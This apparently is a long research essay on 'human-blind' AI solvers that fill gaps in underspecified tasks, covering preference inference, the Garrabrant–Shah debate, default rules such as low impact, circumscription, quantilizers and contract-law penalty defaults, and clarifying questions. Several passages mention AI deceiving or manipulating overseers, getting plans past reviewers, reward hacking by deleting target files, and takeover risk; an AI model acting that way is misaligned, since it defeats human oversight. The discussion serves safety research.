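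The next level, "Do What You Know I Understood", requires a model of what users believe. The AI compares what it expects to happen with what it thinks they expect, and reports any difference. Given the faulty sorting specification, it would warn the author that the output might be empty. Human-blind AI cannot give this warning, even though it would make the system safer. But a system that can tell what its users fail to expect can also tell which errors they would miss, which is the knowledge that worried Kumar and Garrabrant. Authors could write down their expectations for the solver to check (for example, that the output will have three elements), but people rarely write down what they take for granted.

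The top three levels are out of reach. "Do What I Know I Mean" requires a psychological model that predicts how users behave. Such an AI could read a lot of online writing and infer that its user wants the cancer cured out of concern for the patient. At "Do What I Don't Know I Mean", the AI notices when further knowledge might change the user's mind. Normally it should then warn the user rather than act on its guess. At the highest level, *extrapolated volition*, the AI does what its users would ask for if they were as intelligent as it is.

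Human-blind AI can therefore occupy the lowest level and part of the one above. The hierarchy ranks knowledge of users but doesn't cover knowledge of conventions, so a system at the lowest level could still have a complete mathematical dictionary, and would then avoid many of Aletheia's mistakes.

Arbital also lists dangers in climbing the hierarchy. A system that plans according to a complicated model of its users is harder to train and more likely to break, though this matters less if the model only flags problems in other plans. Accurate psychological models also bring the system closer to being able to deceive its programmers. Users may also stop checking the plans of an AI that guesses right 99% of the time, even though it still gets one request in 100 wrong. Arbital suggests that skipping the check would require something more like 99.999999% accuracy, or one error in 100 million. Users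 of a literal solver that regularly returns empty lists have a reason to keep checking.

### What tasks reveal about their makers

Even a system that has never seen any data about people receives information about them through its tasks, because the tasks come from people. *Thoughts on Human Models* calls this information *implicit human models*. For example, a transit system is for people to use, so it is hard to specify the task of designing one without describing them. The passenger data might show that demand peaks twice a day and nearly stops at night, and a solver could use this to infer something about working hours and sleep. Kumar and Garrabrant think that even abstract puzzles contain information about their designers, especially if the designers chose them to resemble problems that people care about.

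*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that uses this kind of leak to fill gaps in instructions. In its main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to say that it should not break the vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. Someone who didn't care about vases would quite possibly have broken it by now, so the robot can infer that Alice does care.

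The robot sees only the current state of the room, $s_0$. It considers different reward weights $\theta$ that Alice might have had, and for each one adds up the probabilities of all the histories $\tau$ that would have led to that state:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

The method calculates these probabilities by assuming that Alice usually chooses the better of two actions when the difference is large, but chooses almost at random when it is small. It picks the weights that best explain the state of the room, with a mild preference for small weights, and adds them to a multiple of the reward that Alice wrote down.

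Shah and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds. A robot that followed only the written reward broke the vase, while one that used the method walked around it. Robots using the method could also infer entire tasks. In one world the written reward was zero, but the robot saw two apples in a basket near some apple trees and began to harvest apples. In another, it saw that a toy train was running and that one battery was gone, and inferred that it should keep the train supplied. Two rules that penalise changes to the world, a type discussed in the next section, also kept the robot from breaking the vase. But robots using these rules did not harvest apples, and they kept the train running only when the written reward included that task.

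The method failed when the vase stood far from any route that Alice would have taken. She would not have broken that vase whether or not she cared about it, so the intact vase was no evidence that she cared, and the robot walked through it. This is the same problem as the lava in inverse reward design. Oddly, the robot did better when it did not know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase.

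The robot's inference also depends on how long it thinks Alice has been there. A robot that assumes she has had 100 time steps to collect apples, and sees only two in the basket, concludes that she doesn't much want apples. The method detects only preferences that people have acted on. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but the robot would not infer this because they did not put it there.

These results are useful for human-blind AI because they show that a solver can recover unstated wishes while assuming little more about the author than that somebody with goals has been in the room. They are also worrying, because they suggest that keeping human data out of training may not keep a capable system ignorant. It could hypothesize that somebody made its tasks and start working out who. The experiments are far from showing that this would happen, because Shah and colleagues told the robot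 how the world worked, which features to consider and that Alice existed.

In the train test, the robot concluded that Alice disliked batteries, because a dislike of batteries and a wish to keep the train running would leave nearly the same evidence. This did no harm, since either motive leads to putting batteries in the train, but it is an example of a general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that observation cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it, even with a preference for simple explanations. Separating the two requires further assumptions, which the paper calls normative assumptions.

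Stuart Armstrong restates the point in terms of information in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. A person's preferences and biases together contain more information than the person's behaviour, even when behaviour includes everything the person would do in situations that never arise. In *toy model of preference bias and extra information*, six different combinations of preferences and biases produce the same bids for an item. Identifying the genuine combination takes another $\log_2 6$ (about 2.6) bits of information, which observing more bids will not provide.

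In the sorting task, an author who forgot a condition and one who wants any ascending list write the same short specification, so a solver cannot tell them apart however many such specifications it sees. It could tell them apart by a complaint about an empty list, but only if it assumes that people complain when they are dissatisfied. A designer can build in that assumption, so Armstrong's argument is not much of an obstacle in a narrow task. His argument does imply that more data about people would not by itself make a solver charitable.

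### Garrabrant and Shah

In February 2021 Shah had a long discussion with Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Thoughts on Human Models*, about their disagreement. Bensinger (2021) published the transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*.

Part of the discussion was about whether modelling people is a matter of degree. The 2019 essay treats it as close to a yes-or-no decision, arguing that developers should model people very well if doing so is a good idea and otherwise not at all. Shah proposed a scale from 0 to 10 instead. A commenter on the transcript suggested an intermediate design, an AI with unlimited ability at physical tasks but the social understanding of a five-year-old.

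Garrabrant accepted the scale, but had come to think that the main reason for staying near zero was the difficulty of oversight. Garrabrant thought that with perhaps 20 years of work, researchers might be able to look inside a system and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people, but saw no hope of telling whether a system thinking about people was trying to manipulate or help them. If that is right, the only enforceable line is the one between modelling people and not modelling them.

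It is unclear which side of that line a list of conventions would fall on. Garrabrant suggested, as a rough guide, looking for *mutual information* between the system and people, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A participant pointed out that this sets too low a bar, and that it would be better to ignore whatever follows from physics and other background facts. This is $I(K;H \mid D)$, where $K$ is the system's knowledge, $H$ is facts about people and $D$ is the background facts. Garrabrant agreed that plain mutual information was not the right measure. The improved version excludes chemistry that happens to apply to human bodies, but it would still count the definition of "sort", which physics does not imply and which a solver could hardly use to manipulate anyone. An enforceable line would therefore also have to depend on what the information can be used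 for.

They also disagreed about where information about people comes from. Shah first said that it depends mainly on the task, and only slightly on how developers train the system. The test case was *iterated distillation and amplification*, a proposal to train AI systems repeatedly on the work of human experts who have AI assistants. Shah thought that a physics system trained this way need not know much about people. Garrabrant answered that the experts would also oversee the system, which would bring in the richness of human thinking even if the task did not.

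This changed Shah's mind to some extent. Feedback on a system's results alone can be almost independent of human psychology, but if people also judge how the system reached those results, it will learn about its judges. Shah guessed that judging the process might multiply the human information in a physics system by 10 (a number Shah said was made up), but add only 1% to a sales or marketing system, which would already need so much information about people. Many safety researchers, including Shah, want people to check how AI systems reason, and keeping a system human-blind would mean giving up much of that kind of training.

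Shah offered AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as proof that AI can do superhuman scientific work without learning from people how to reason. AlphaFold is a good example of a human-blind solver, but it doesn't show much about how such a solver would handle gaps in a task's specification. Its builders gave it one fixed question to answer for every protein, so it never has to decide what a biologist meant. Garrabrant noted that AI may be able to answer some physics questions only if developers teach it how people break problems down. Shah agreed, and would have bet against training a system to reason well about science *in general* without human examples, since it would have to discover reasoning through something like evolution.

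Developments since then support that bet. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls the present the era of language models and agents in mathematics. Its examples include GPT-5.2 Pro, Aletheia and OpenAI's Astra, which solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science with computer-checked proofs. Developers evidently found it easier to start from human writing. The alternative may still be possible, since few have seriously tried it on general scientific reasoning.

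The two finished with different priorities. Garrabrant thought it moderately likely that systems which do not model people would be significantly easier to make safe, and saw a small but real chance that such systems could be enough to secure a good future. Garrabrant was not confident that they were the safer choice, because searching for a way to reason without human guidance might produce a system whose thinking nobody understands, a different danger from manipulation. But Garrabrant was dissatisfied with every existing plan and wanted researchers to keep this neglected option open.

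Shah would not have put resources into it. Shah expected a system that avoided modelling people to be safer while it was only somewhat more intelligent than humans, but more frightening far beyond that level, because a system that wanted resources could quickly learn about the people who controlled them. Shah also thought plans that rely on human oversight were more than 100 times as likely to work. Even so, Shah favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. The two were fairly close on the narrower question of which tasks to give AI.

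## Default rules that choose an answer without modelling the author

The third premise of the dilemma would be false if a default rule, fixed in advance, could fill gaps well without information about the author. Researchers have proposed many rules that might do this, mostly for other problems. Some choose among readings of a task, and others directly among answers. Many of them return [1,2,3] for the faulty sorting specification if somebody sets them up well, so whether they refute the premise depends on what that person has to know.

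### Rules that choose among readings

Suppose a solver has a list of $k$ readings, and $S_i$ is the set of answers that meet reading $i$. A cautious rule is to return only an answer in

$$S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_k,$$

which is right whichever of the readings the author had in mind. "Return a list in ascending order" might mean any ascending list, one of the same length as the input, or one with the same elements. For [3,1,2], only [1,2,3] meets all three readings, so the solver can return it without deciding between them.

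This fails if the list omits the intended reading. If the list contains only "any ascending list" and "same length", the solver could return [1,1,1]. Writing the list therefore takes some knowledge of authors, since somebody has to realise that a person might mean "same elements". That is easier than predicting what a particular author wants, because it doesn't require estimating how likely each reading is.

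Extra readings are often harmless, but some conflict. Lahiri's two readings of a request to remove duplicates require different lists, so no answer satisfies both. Adding "strictly ascending" to the sorting readings changes nothing for [3,1,2] but leaves no possible answer for [2,2,1]. A longer list of readings is therefore more likely to include the intended one, but it also makes it more likely that no answer satisfies them all.

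A solver can avoid such conflicts by giving a separate answer for each reading. If it tries short lists first, it returns the empty list for "any ascending list", [1,1,1] for "same length" and [1,2,3] for "same elements". The author then picks the one they wanted.

Erdős problem 741 shows how useful this can be. The problem uses the word "density", roughly the share of the positive integers that a set contains, but this share may never approach a single value as more integers are counted. One in nine of the numbers below 10, 100 or 1,000 begins with the digit 1, but more than half of those below 20, 200 or 2,000 do. The numbers beginning with 1 therefore have a *lower density* of 1/9, an *upper density* of 5/9 and no exact density. *FrontierMath Erdős*, the September 2026 paper on Epoch AI's benchmark, reports that an earlier proof-search agent disproved the first part of problem 741 for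 exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density is still open. A bare "yes" or "no" would have misled anyone who had a different density in mind.

Mathematicians can read several answers and use whichever they like, but a city can build only one transit network. The number of readings also grows quickly. For example, ten terms with two meanings each give 1,024 combinations. If the author has to choose among the answers, the rule becomes a way of asking the author, which the next section covers.

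The solver could instead take the hardest reading. If every answer that satisfies one reading also satisfies another, the first is at least as hard. "Same elements" is therefore the hardest of the three sorting readings, and the solver returns [1,2,3]. When neither reading's answers all satisfy the other, the solver needs another measure of difficulty, such as its own search time.

This rule assumes that authors ask hard questions. That is reasonable for a list of open problems, because somebody would probably have answered the easy ones already. The rule would have excluded the trivial solutions to problem 728, and it usually agrees with Bloom's choices for the benchmark. One of those choices was in problem 138, which concerns the *van der Waerden number* $W(k)$, the smallest $N$ such that every colouring of the numbers from 1 to $N$ with two colours gives $k$ evenly spaced numbers the same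 colour. Bloom chose the question of whether $W(k)^{1/k}$ tends to infinity, which would mean that $W(k)$ eventually outgrows every exponential. The earlier agent had settled only a variant. Erdős had posed that variant too, so the result was still wanted, but the problem remains open.

However, the rule would have failed on problem 124 if Erdős meant the easy version. It is less suited to everyday work, because the hardest reading of a request may be more than the person wants or may have no solution. Someone who asks for a bridge that can withstand strong winds does not want to pay for one that can withstand the strongest wind physically possible.

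### Easy answers as a warning

A solver could also answer under any reading it chose, but treat an unexpectedly easy answer as a sign that it had misread the task or that the specification was faulty. Feldt reasoned this way when nearly perfect designs for aircraft brakes appeared almost at once.

For sorting, checking whether the answer depends on the input is more useful than checking speed, because sorting is easy anyway. The empty list meets the faulty specification for every input, so a program could return it without reading the input. If the specification also required "same length", a program could still fill the output with 1s and ignore everything about the input except the number of elements. This check requires only the assumption that authors supply inputs for a reason.

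For open problems the solver has to compare how hard the problem was with how hard it should have been. Suppose one statement in ten contains a slip that makes it easy, and a solver answers half of these within an hour but only 1% of the sound ones. The probability that a problem it answers within an hour contains a slip is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.85.$$

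If the solver improves enough to answer 30% of the sound problems within an hour, the probability falls to about 16%. Strong solvers will therefore produce many false alarms unless someone keeps adjusting what counts as easy.

*FrontierMath Erdős* contains a likely example. Models had $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each of the 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two in the main run, and four other models settled none. One of the two was problem 74, about graphs in which every piece with $n$ points becomes two-colourable after removing at most $f(n)$ lines. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi suspected that such a graph could need infinitely many colours, however slowly $f$ grew. GPT-6 Astra proved that if $f$ grows slowly enough, three colours always suffice.

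It succeeded on problem 74 in all six attempts, including extra runs outside the main test. The cheapest run took five hours and cost $47, and the argument in the main run was elementary. A rule that distrusts easy answers might well have flagged this result, although Bloom had picked the problem as one of the most difficult and interesting still open. A flag does little harm if it only makes somebody reread the statement, but a solver that discards flagged answers would lose a real discovery here.

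### Changing as little as possible

Other default rules leave the reading alone and rank the answers. A *minimal-change* rule returns the answer closest to the input. If $x$ is the input and $d$ measures distance, the solver returns

$$\arg\min_{y \in S} d(x,y).$$

The result depends on $d$. The table gives the ascending lists nearest to [3,1,2] if every element must be 1, 2 or 3.

| What counts as one change | Nearest ascending list | Changes needed |
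|---|---|---|
| Deleting, inserting or replacing an element | [1,2] or [1,1,2] | 1 |
| Replacing an element | [1,1,2] | 1 |
| Swapping two neighbours | [1,2,3] | 2 |
| Moving an element to any position | [1,2,3] | 1 |

Deleting the 3 from [3,1,2] leaves a sorted list after one edit but loses an element. Swapping neighbours takes two steps, first to [1,3,2] and then to [1,2,3]. The swap metric succeeds because swaps cannot add or remove elements, so choosing it already supplies the missing condition that the output be a permutation of the input.

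Under the swap metric, a solver that makes as few swaps as possible also keeps the two customers called Smith in their original order, because swapping them would be an extra change. The result is a stable sort, which some authors want but forget to request, and which also suits authors who don't care how ties are ordered.

Minimal change is less useful for design tasks. Many have no starting point, and when there is one, the author may want to get rid of most of it. A solver that improves an old transit network by changing as few routes as possible will tend to keep the network's mistakes.

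*Low impact* applies the same idea to the world outside the answer. Arbital describes it as the open problem of getting an AI to do its task with as few side effects as possible. A simple version chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$U(a) - \lambda\, d(w_a, w_0),$$

where $U$ is the task's score, $w_a$ is the world after the action, $w_0$ is the world if the AI had done nothing, and $\lambda$ says how much side effects count.

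A rule against disturbing the rest of the world does not help with the sorting task, because returning the empty list disturbs it no more than returning [1,2,3] does. Such a rule would help with the evolving program that got a perfect score by deleting the target files. In the household experiment by Shah and colleagues, rules of this kind stopped the robot from breaking the vase without working out whether Alice cared about vases.

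But somebody has to decide which side effects count. Moving through a room displaces many air molecules, and a metric that counted every molecule equally might treat this as a bigger change than breaking a vase. The weights that correct this reflect what people care about, so the rule still contains information about the author. If $\lambda$ is too large, the AI does nothing. Some useful results, such as a cure for cancer, are also large changes in themselves. In the comments on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky warns that a naive version could lead an AI to take over the universe to minimise its measured impact.

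### Circumscription

McCarthy's 1980 paper *Circumscription* starts from a well-known puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines a person who suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge, since the puzzle does not rule one out. The person suggests a helicopter when the poser excludes bridges, and objects that the boat might leak when told the standard solution.

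No puzzle can list everything that is absent. McCarthy's remedy is to assume that the only things with a given property are those that must have it if the stated facts are true. To *circumscribe* a property $P$ in a statement $A$ is to assume

$$A(P) \;\wedge\; \forall P'\,\big[(A(P') \wedge P' \subseteq P) \rightarrow P' = P\big],$$

which says that no smaller set of things could have the property and still make the statement true. If $P$ is "prevents the boat from crossing", and nothing in the puzzle or in common knowledge about boats implies that such a thing exists, the solver concludes that the boat works. It can exclude the bridge in the same way. If the puzzle later mentions a bridge, the conclusion that there is none disappears.

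Circumscription can give different answers to the sorting task, depending on what the solver minimises. If it minimises the elements that occur in the output, it returns the empty list, because the specification does not require the output to contain any elements. If it minimises the elements that occur a different number of times in the output than in the input, it returns [1,2,3].

McCarthy (1984) ran into the same difficulty in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, which minimises a property called "abnormal". Birds fly unless they are abnormal in a certain respect, and penguins and ostriches are abnormal in that respect. The method works if the program may revise only what is abnormal and what flies. If it may also revise what counts as a bird, penguin, ostrich or canary, it can eliminate every abnormality by concluding that there are no birds. McCarthy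 suggested recording the choice of what to minimise and what to revise in a separate "policy" database, and admitted that this was somewhat unsatisfactory.

Circumscription does not always determine an answer. If we know only that A or B is a block, it lets us infer that there is exactly one block, but not which one it is.

A related rule, to use as few objects as possible, would have helped with Erdős problem 75. Any graph with chromatic number $\aleph_1$ has at least $\aleph_1$ points. A solver looking for the smallest suitable graph would have had to ask whether $\aleph_1$ points are enough, the question Erdős left out of the faulty version.

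McCarthy says that people who set puzzles follow a convention that nothing relevant exists beyond what they mention or what follows from it. The assumption that there is no bridge is therefore almost a rule of inference in a puzzle, but it should be only a conjecture for someone who meets the six travellers beside a real river. Formal mathematics is more like a puzzle than engineering is, so circumscription is safer for AI that proves theorems than for AI that designs machines.

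### Staying close to familiar answers

The *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor introduced in a paper for a 2016 workshop, limits how unusual an answer can be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, explains the method in its announcement *New paper* (2015). The solver starts from a *base distribution* $\gamma$, which gives each possible action a probability. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution. With $q = 0.1$, it picks from the best tenth.

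Keeping only a fraction $q$ of the distribution can multiply the probability of any action by at most $1/q$. If $c(a) \ge 0$ is the cost of action $a$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ therefore has at most ten times the expected cost of acting on the base distribution directly. The bound holds for every such cost, including those nobody thought to write into the score, which makes the method attractive for underspecified tasks.

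In the sorting task, the quantilizer's output depends almost entirely on the base distribution. If the base distribution is uniform over the 40 lists of up to three elements and the score checks only for ascending order, the top half consists of the 20 ascending lists. The quantilizer then returns [1,2,3] only 5% of the time, as the literal solver did. If the base distribution covers only the six rearrangements of the input, the top sixth is [1,2,3]. If the base distribution imitates people who return [1,2,3] 90% of the time, an unsorted list 9% of the time and an empty list 1% of the time, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ returns [1,2,3] about 99% of the time.

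MIRI suggests this last kind of base distribution, which weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them. That defeats the purpose of human-blind AI, because the distribution is itself a model of what people do. Developers could instead use the output of an older and weaker program, but then the guarantee is only as good as that program's behaviour.

Quantilizers are also poorly suited to finding something nobody has found before. If the base distribution produces a correct proof once in a trillion attempts, $q$ has to be close to one in a trillion for the solver to find it reliably, and the bound then allows a trillionfold increase in expected harm. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, partly because the factor of ten can apply to each decision and so compound to ten billion over ten decisions.

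A *conservative concept* keeps answers close to examples the author has accepted. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* defines the task as finding a category that is simple, fits the examples and includes as little else as possible. Suppose somebody says 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits but is far too broad. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" has nine members, and "primes from 3 to 19" has seven. The narrowest category is just a list of the four accepted numbers, so a solver that used it would never produce anything new.

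For the sorting task, suppose the author shows that [5,2] becomes [2,5] and [9,4,7] becomes [4,7,9]. "Any ascending list" fits these examples, but "the input's elements in ascending order" also fits and allows far fewer outputs, so the solver returns [1,2,3] for [3,1,2]. The examples are evidence about the author, but only about which answers were acceptable for two inputs. Neither input has repeated elements, and if the solver concludes that sorting applies only to inputs without repeats, it will return nothing for [2,2,1].

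*Learning a concept using only positive examples* considers a nanofactory that has to make burritos resembling a set of examples, each described atom by atom. The factory learns only from accepted examples in order to identify a region that contains no edge cases. This approach would probably have prevented the lens more than 20 metres thick, since nobody would have included anything like it among the accepted designs. But it might also exclude an optical system twice as good as the existing ones if it looked too different from them. People want STEM AI largely for its unfamiliar answers, so this conservatism can give up much of the benefit.

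### What courts do with gaps in contracts

Contracts are specifications that people write for each other, and courts have to decide what happens when they are incomplete. *Default Rule Project* (Schwartz and Scott, 2016) says that much of contract law consists of default rules that fill in what the parties left blank. *Democratic Defaults* (Stone, 2026) cites the legal scholar Richard Craswell's argument that theories basing contract law on the morality of promising cannot determine how courts should fill these gaps. A solver has the same problem, since its duty to satisfy the specification does not determine which default it should use.

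In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner distinguished two kinds of default. A *majoritarian default* supplies the term that most parties would have chosen. A *penalty default* supplies a term that at least one party does not want, which gives that party a reason to state what it wants. American sales law has examples of both. If a contract for goods omits the price, a court generally supplies a reasonable one. If it omits the quantity, the court generally does not supply one, so the quantity is effectively zero and there is nothing to enforce.

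For the sorting task, a majoritarian default is to reuse the input's elements, while a penalty default is to return the empty list, which likewise sets the quantity to zero. A literal solver that tries the shortest answers first therefore applies a penalty default, though nobody designed it to. Seeing the empty list prompts the author to add the missing condition, and the solver then returns [1,2,3].

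A penalty default works only if the task's author notices the bad result, and a transit plan that lacks one safety feature gives the author no reason to state the missing requirement. For a large design, a good penalty default would be an unmistakable failure, such as a blank page, but nothing makes a literal solver produce one.

Majoritarian defaults can mislead as well. Suppose a share $m$ of authors want the default and the rest do not notice it. Each of the others receives a plausible but unwanted answer, at a cost of $L$. Under a penalty default, every author has to state the condition, at a cost of $c$. The penalty default is then cheaper on average when

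$$(1-m)\,L > c.$$

If 99% of authors want a true sort, the penalty default is better only if getting a wrong list is more than 100 times as bad as having to write the permutation condition. An error in an ordinary list will rarely be that bad, but an error in a controller for aircraft brakes easily could be.

Ayres (2002) says that he and Gertner showed, in a simple model, that the optimal legal rule can depend on subtle differences in the parties' costs of contracting. A human-blind solver cannot estimate such costs, so its builders would have to choose defaults for each kind of task in advance.

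Majoritarian defaults can also require a lot of information about the parties. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, discusses gaps such as a missing price, where the missing term only affects how the parties divide their gains. No single price is the most efficient, so a court trying to imitate the bargain they would have reached must consider their relative bargaining power. Filling such a gap requires something much closer to a model of the author than applying a convention about the word "sort" does.

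Penalty defaults usually suit a human-blind solver better where mistakes are serious. Ayres and Gertner recommend them partly to make the better-informed party reveal what it knows. One of their examples is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case in which a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft for replacement. The court refused to make the carrier pay for lost profits that it had no reason to expect. That rule gives customers a reason to tell carriers what depends on a delivery. With a human-blind solver, the author is always the better-informed party, because only the author knows what the task is for.

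Legal scholars have argued about how far penalty defaults exist in contract law, and Ayres (2006), in *Ya-Huh*, argued that they do exist and should. A mixture seems sensible for solvers, which could use majoritarian defaults for terms with a settled meaning and penalty defaults for omissions where a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

### Whether a default rule is an author model

One objection is that default rules only move the author model from the solver into the rule. "Reuse the input's elements" is a good rule because most people who ask for a sorted list want the same elements back. A charitable solver whose author model never changes also gives a fixed answer to each specification, so a designer could write all those answers in a very long table and call the table a default rule. On this view, a default rule is an author model fixed in advance, and a solver that uses one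 is not human-blind.

Nobody can tell a default rule from an author model from the answers alone. The important difference is what else each lets a solver do. A rule about sorting would not help a solver get a bad transit plan past a reviewer, but an author model that can fill gaps in any task might. A short rule is also easy to inspect, because a person can read it and see everything it contains about people.

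A published default also has the advantage of settling who must mention an exception. In McCarthy's lecture *Common Sense Reasoning*, a customer orders a birdcage and the builder leaves off the top. A judge will side with the customer, even though nobody said that the bird could fly. If the builder includes a top and the customer complains that it was wasted on a penguin, the judge will side with the builder, because the customer should have mentioned the penguin. McCarthy adds that this convention does not depend on most birds being able to fly. If nearly everyone who ordered a cage owned a penguin, it would be inefficient but not incorrect.

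Authors can adapt to a published default, so the solver does not have to predict what they mean, as it would with an author model. If they know that the solver keeps the input's elements unless told otherwise, they can request a true sort without stating that condition. This works only if authors know the default and have a clear way to override it. *Regulating Opt-Out* similarly argues that legal scholars, after decades of studying which defaults to set, should now ask how parties may contract around them.

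How well these replies work depends on the rule.

| Rule | What the designer supplies | Would it help predict people? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy or answer every reading | A list of readings | Very little |
| Take the hardest reading | The assumption that authors ask hard questions | Very little |
| Minimal change | A measure of distance | Very little |
| Circumscription | What to minimise and what may vary | Very little |
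| Conservative concepts | Answers that the author accepted | A little, and more with many examples |
| Low impact | Weights on different side effects | Somewhat, if the weights are detailed |
| Quantilizer based on human actions | Probabilities of what people do | Yes |

The quantilizer based on human actions is the clearest case where the objection succeeds. Non-conflictingness, a requirement from reactive synthesis, is at the other extreme, since a controller must only leave its environment some way to reach its goals. The remaining rules are in between, and they get closer to an author model as designers add detail. Somebody could still check a few hundred short rules, but a table learned from millions of human choices would be hard to inspect, and a capable solver might be able to infer a good deal about people from it.

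In the comments on Arbital's page about task-directed AI, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, told Yudkowsky that an AI probably could not carry out instructions well without being able to make similarly good predictions about its user. Christiano saw little hope for a short rule like "do no harm" unless it involved predicting what the user would call harm.

Yudkowsky answered that a low-impact rule would probably be much easier to specify than everything people value, though still far from trivial. Under such a rule, the AI would try not to affect things needlessly and would report any large effects it expected, so that the user could check them. It would avoid some effects that the user would not have minded and request some unnecessary checks.

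Christiano was not persuaded that it was easier. He thought very weak models of human behaviour would be enough to avoid most of the really bad failures, and that errors in predicting people would mostly be harmless. For example, a system does not need a subtle understanding of human values to predict that its user would not ask to be killed. If Christiano is right, a crude author model might do the same job as a default rule. It would also be less dangerous than the detailed models that worried Kumar and Garrabrant, as long as it stayed crude while the rest of the system became more capable.

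## Detecting an ambiguous task and asking the author

Instead of following a default rule, a solver could ask the author what they meant. It first has to notice that the task is ambiguous, but it can do this without knowing anything about the author. It finds one answer that meets the specification and then searches for a different one that also does. If $S(x,y)$ means that answer $y$ meets the specification for input $x$, the solver looks for $y$ and $y'$ such that

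$$S(x,y) \wedge S(x,y') \wedge y \neq y'.$$

For the input [3,1,2], both [1,2,3] and the empty list satisfy the faulty sorting specification. If the author adds the condition that the output must be a permutation of the input, only [1,2,3] satisfies it.

This test finds specifications that are too loose, but not ones that precisely describe the wrong task. For example, the faulty version of Erdős problem 75 has only one right verdict when treated as a statement to prove or disprove, so the test would not flag it.

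### Distinguishing inputs

When the answer is a program, two candidates may agree on most inputs, so the solver also has to find an input on which they differ. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, built a synthesiser that does this. It assembles programs without loops from a fixed library of components, and it learns what the program should do from an *oracle*, a source of correct outputs. *Sciduction* (2012) describes the procedure:

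1. Choose one or more inputs at random and get the correct outputs from the oracle.
2. Find a program that fits all the examples so far.
3. Search for another program that fits them but behaves differently, along with an input on which the two programs disagree (a *distinguishing input*).
4. If there is no such program, return the one from step 2. Otherwise, ask the oracle for the correct output on the distinguishing input, add it to the examples and go back to step 2.

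Suppose a solver has three candidates for the sorting task. One always returns the empty list, one sorts, and one sorts and removes repeats. All three produce ascending lists. The empty-list program and the sorting program disagree on [3,1,2], so the solver asks the author for the right output. The author says [1,2,3], which eliminates the empty-list program. The remaining two agree on [3,1,2], but for [2,2,1] one returns [1,2,2] and the other [1,2]. The author says [1,2,2], which leaves only the sorting program. The author didn't have to state the permutation condition or even realise that it was missing.

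Jha and colleagues used the method to make sense of programs that had been deliberately scrambled, as malware often is. The scrambled program was the oracle, since anyone can run it and see what it returns. One program multiplied its input by 45 in a very roundabout way. In less than half a second, the synthesiser replaced it with a version that computes $y + 4y = 5y$ and then $5y + 8 \cdot 5y = 45y$. *Sciduction* notes that the oracle could also be a human user.

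The method is guaranteed to find the right program only if the library can express it. If it can't, the synthesiser may report that nothing fits or return a wrong program that fits every example. Suppose the solver above could express only the empty-list program and the one that removes repeats. After the author's answer for [3,1,2], it would have one candidate left and stop without asking about repeats. Finding no second answer is therefore evidence of a clear task only if the solver considered enough candidates.

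### The number of questions

No yes-or-no question is guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the candidates. Identifying one of the 20 ascending lists for [3,1,2] can therefore take five questions, as the solver goes from 20 candidates to 10, 5, 3, 2 and finally 1. Asking "Must the output have the same elements as the input?" identifies the list with one question if the answer is yes. For the 92,378 ascending lists of ten numbers, halving can take 17 questions, while a yes to the question about elements is still enough to identify the list.

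Yet the usual ways of choosing questions would rank the question about elements very low. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, present Socrates, a tool that asks users multiple-choice questions about what a program should do. They score a question partly by its *disambiguation power*, the share of candidates that it is certain to eliminate whatever the user answers. If $H$ is the set of candidates and $H_i$ contains those that fit answer $i$, this is

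$$1 - \max_i \frac{|H_i|}{|H|}.$$

A question that splits the 20 lists evenly scores 0.5. The question about elements scores 0.05, because the answer "no" would eliminate just one list. Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, show that finding the most useful question is hard in general, and settle for asking the one with the highest expected information gain. If all 20 lists are equally likely, the even split yields one bit and the question about elements yields roughly 0.29 bits.

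The question about elements is good only because authors usually answer yes. Suppose a share $p$ of authors do, and that after a "no" the solver halves the remaining 19 lists until one is left. The average number of questions is then at most

$$1 + 5(1-p),$$

which is 1.25 if $p$ is 95%. It is below five whenever $p$ is more than 20%. The solver therefore needs some idea of what authors want, but only a rough one. If the two possible mistakes are equally costly, a charitable solver that returns [1,2,3] without asking needs the author to be more likely than not to want a true sort. A solver that asks can be much less sure, because a bad guess costs one wasted question instead of a wrong answer.

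The solver also has to be able to generate the question. Socrates builds its questions from lists of properties that designers write for each kind of task. In one example, a user wants to blur every face in a photo collection except her own and supplies one edited photo. That photo also fits the rules "blur everyone who isn't smiling" and "blur everyone who isn't blonde". Socrates describes an imaginary photo in which the user appears with a smiling person who isn't blonde and a blonde person who isn't smiling, and asks who should stay unblurred. If the designers had left hair colour off the list, Socrates could not have asked about it.

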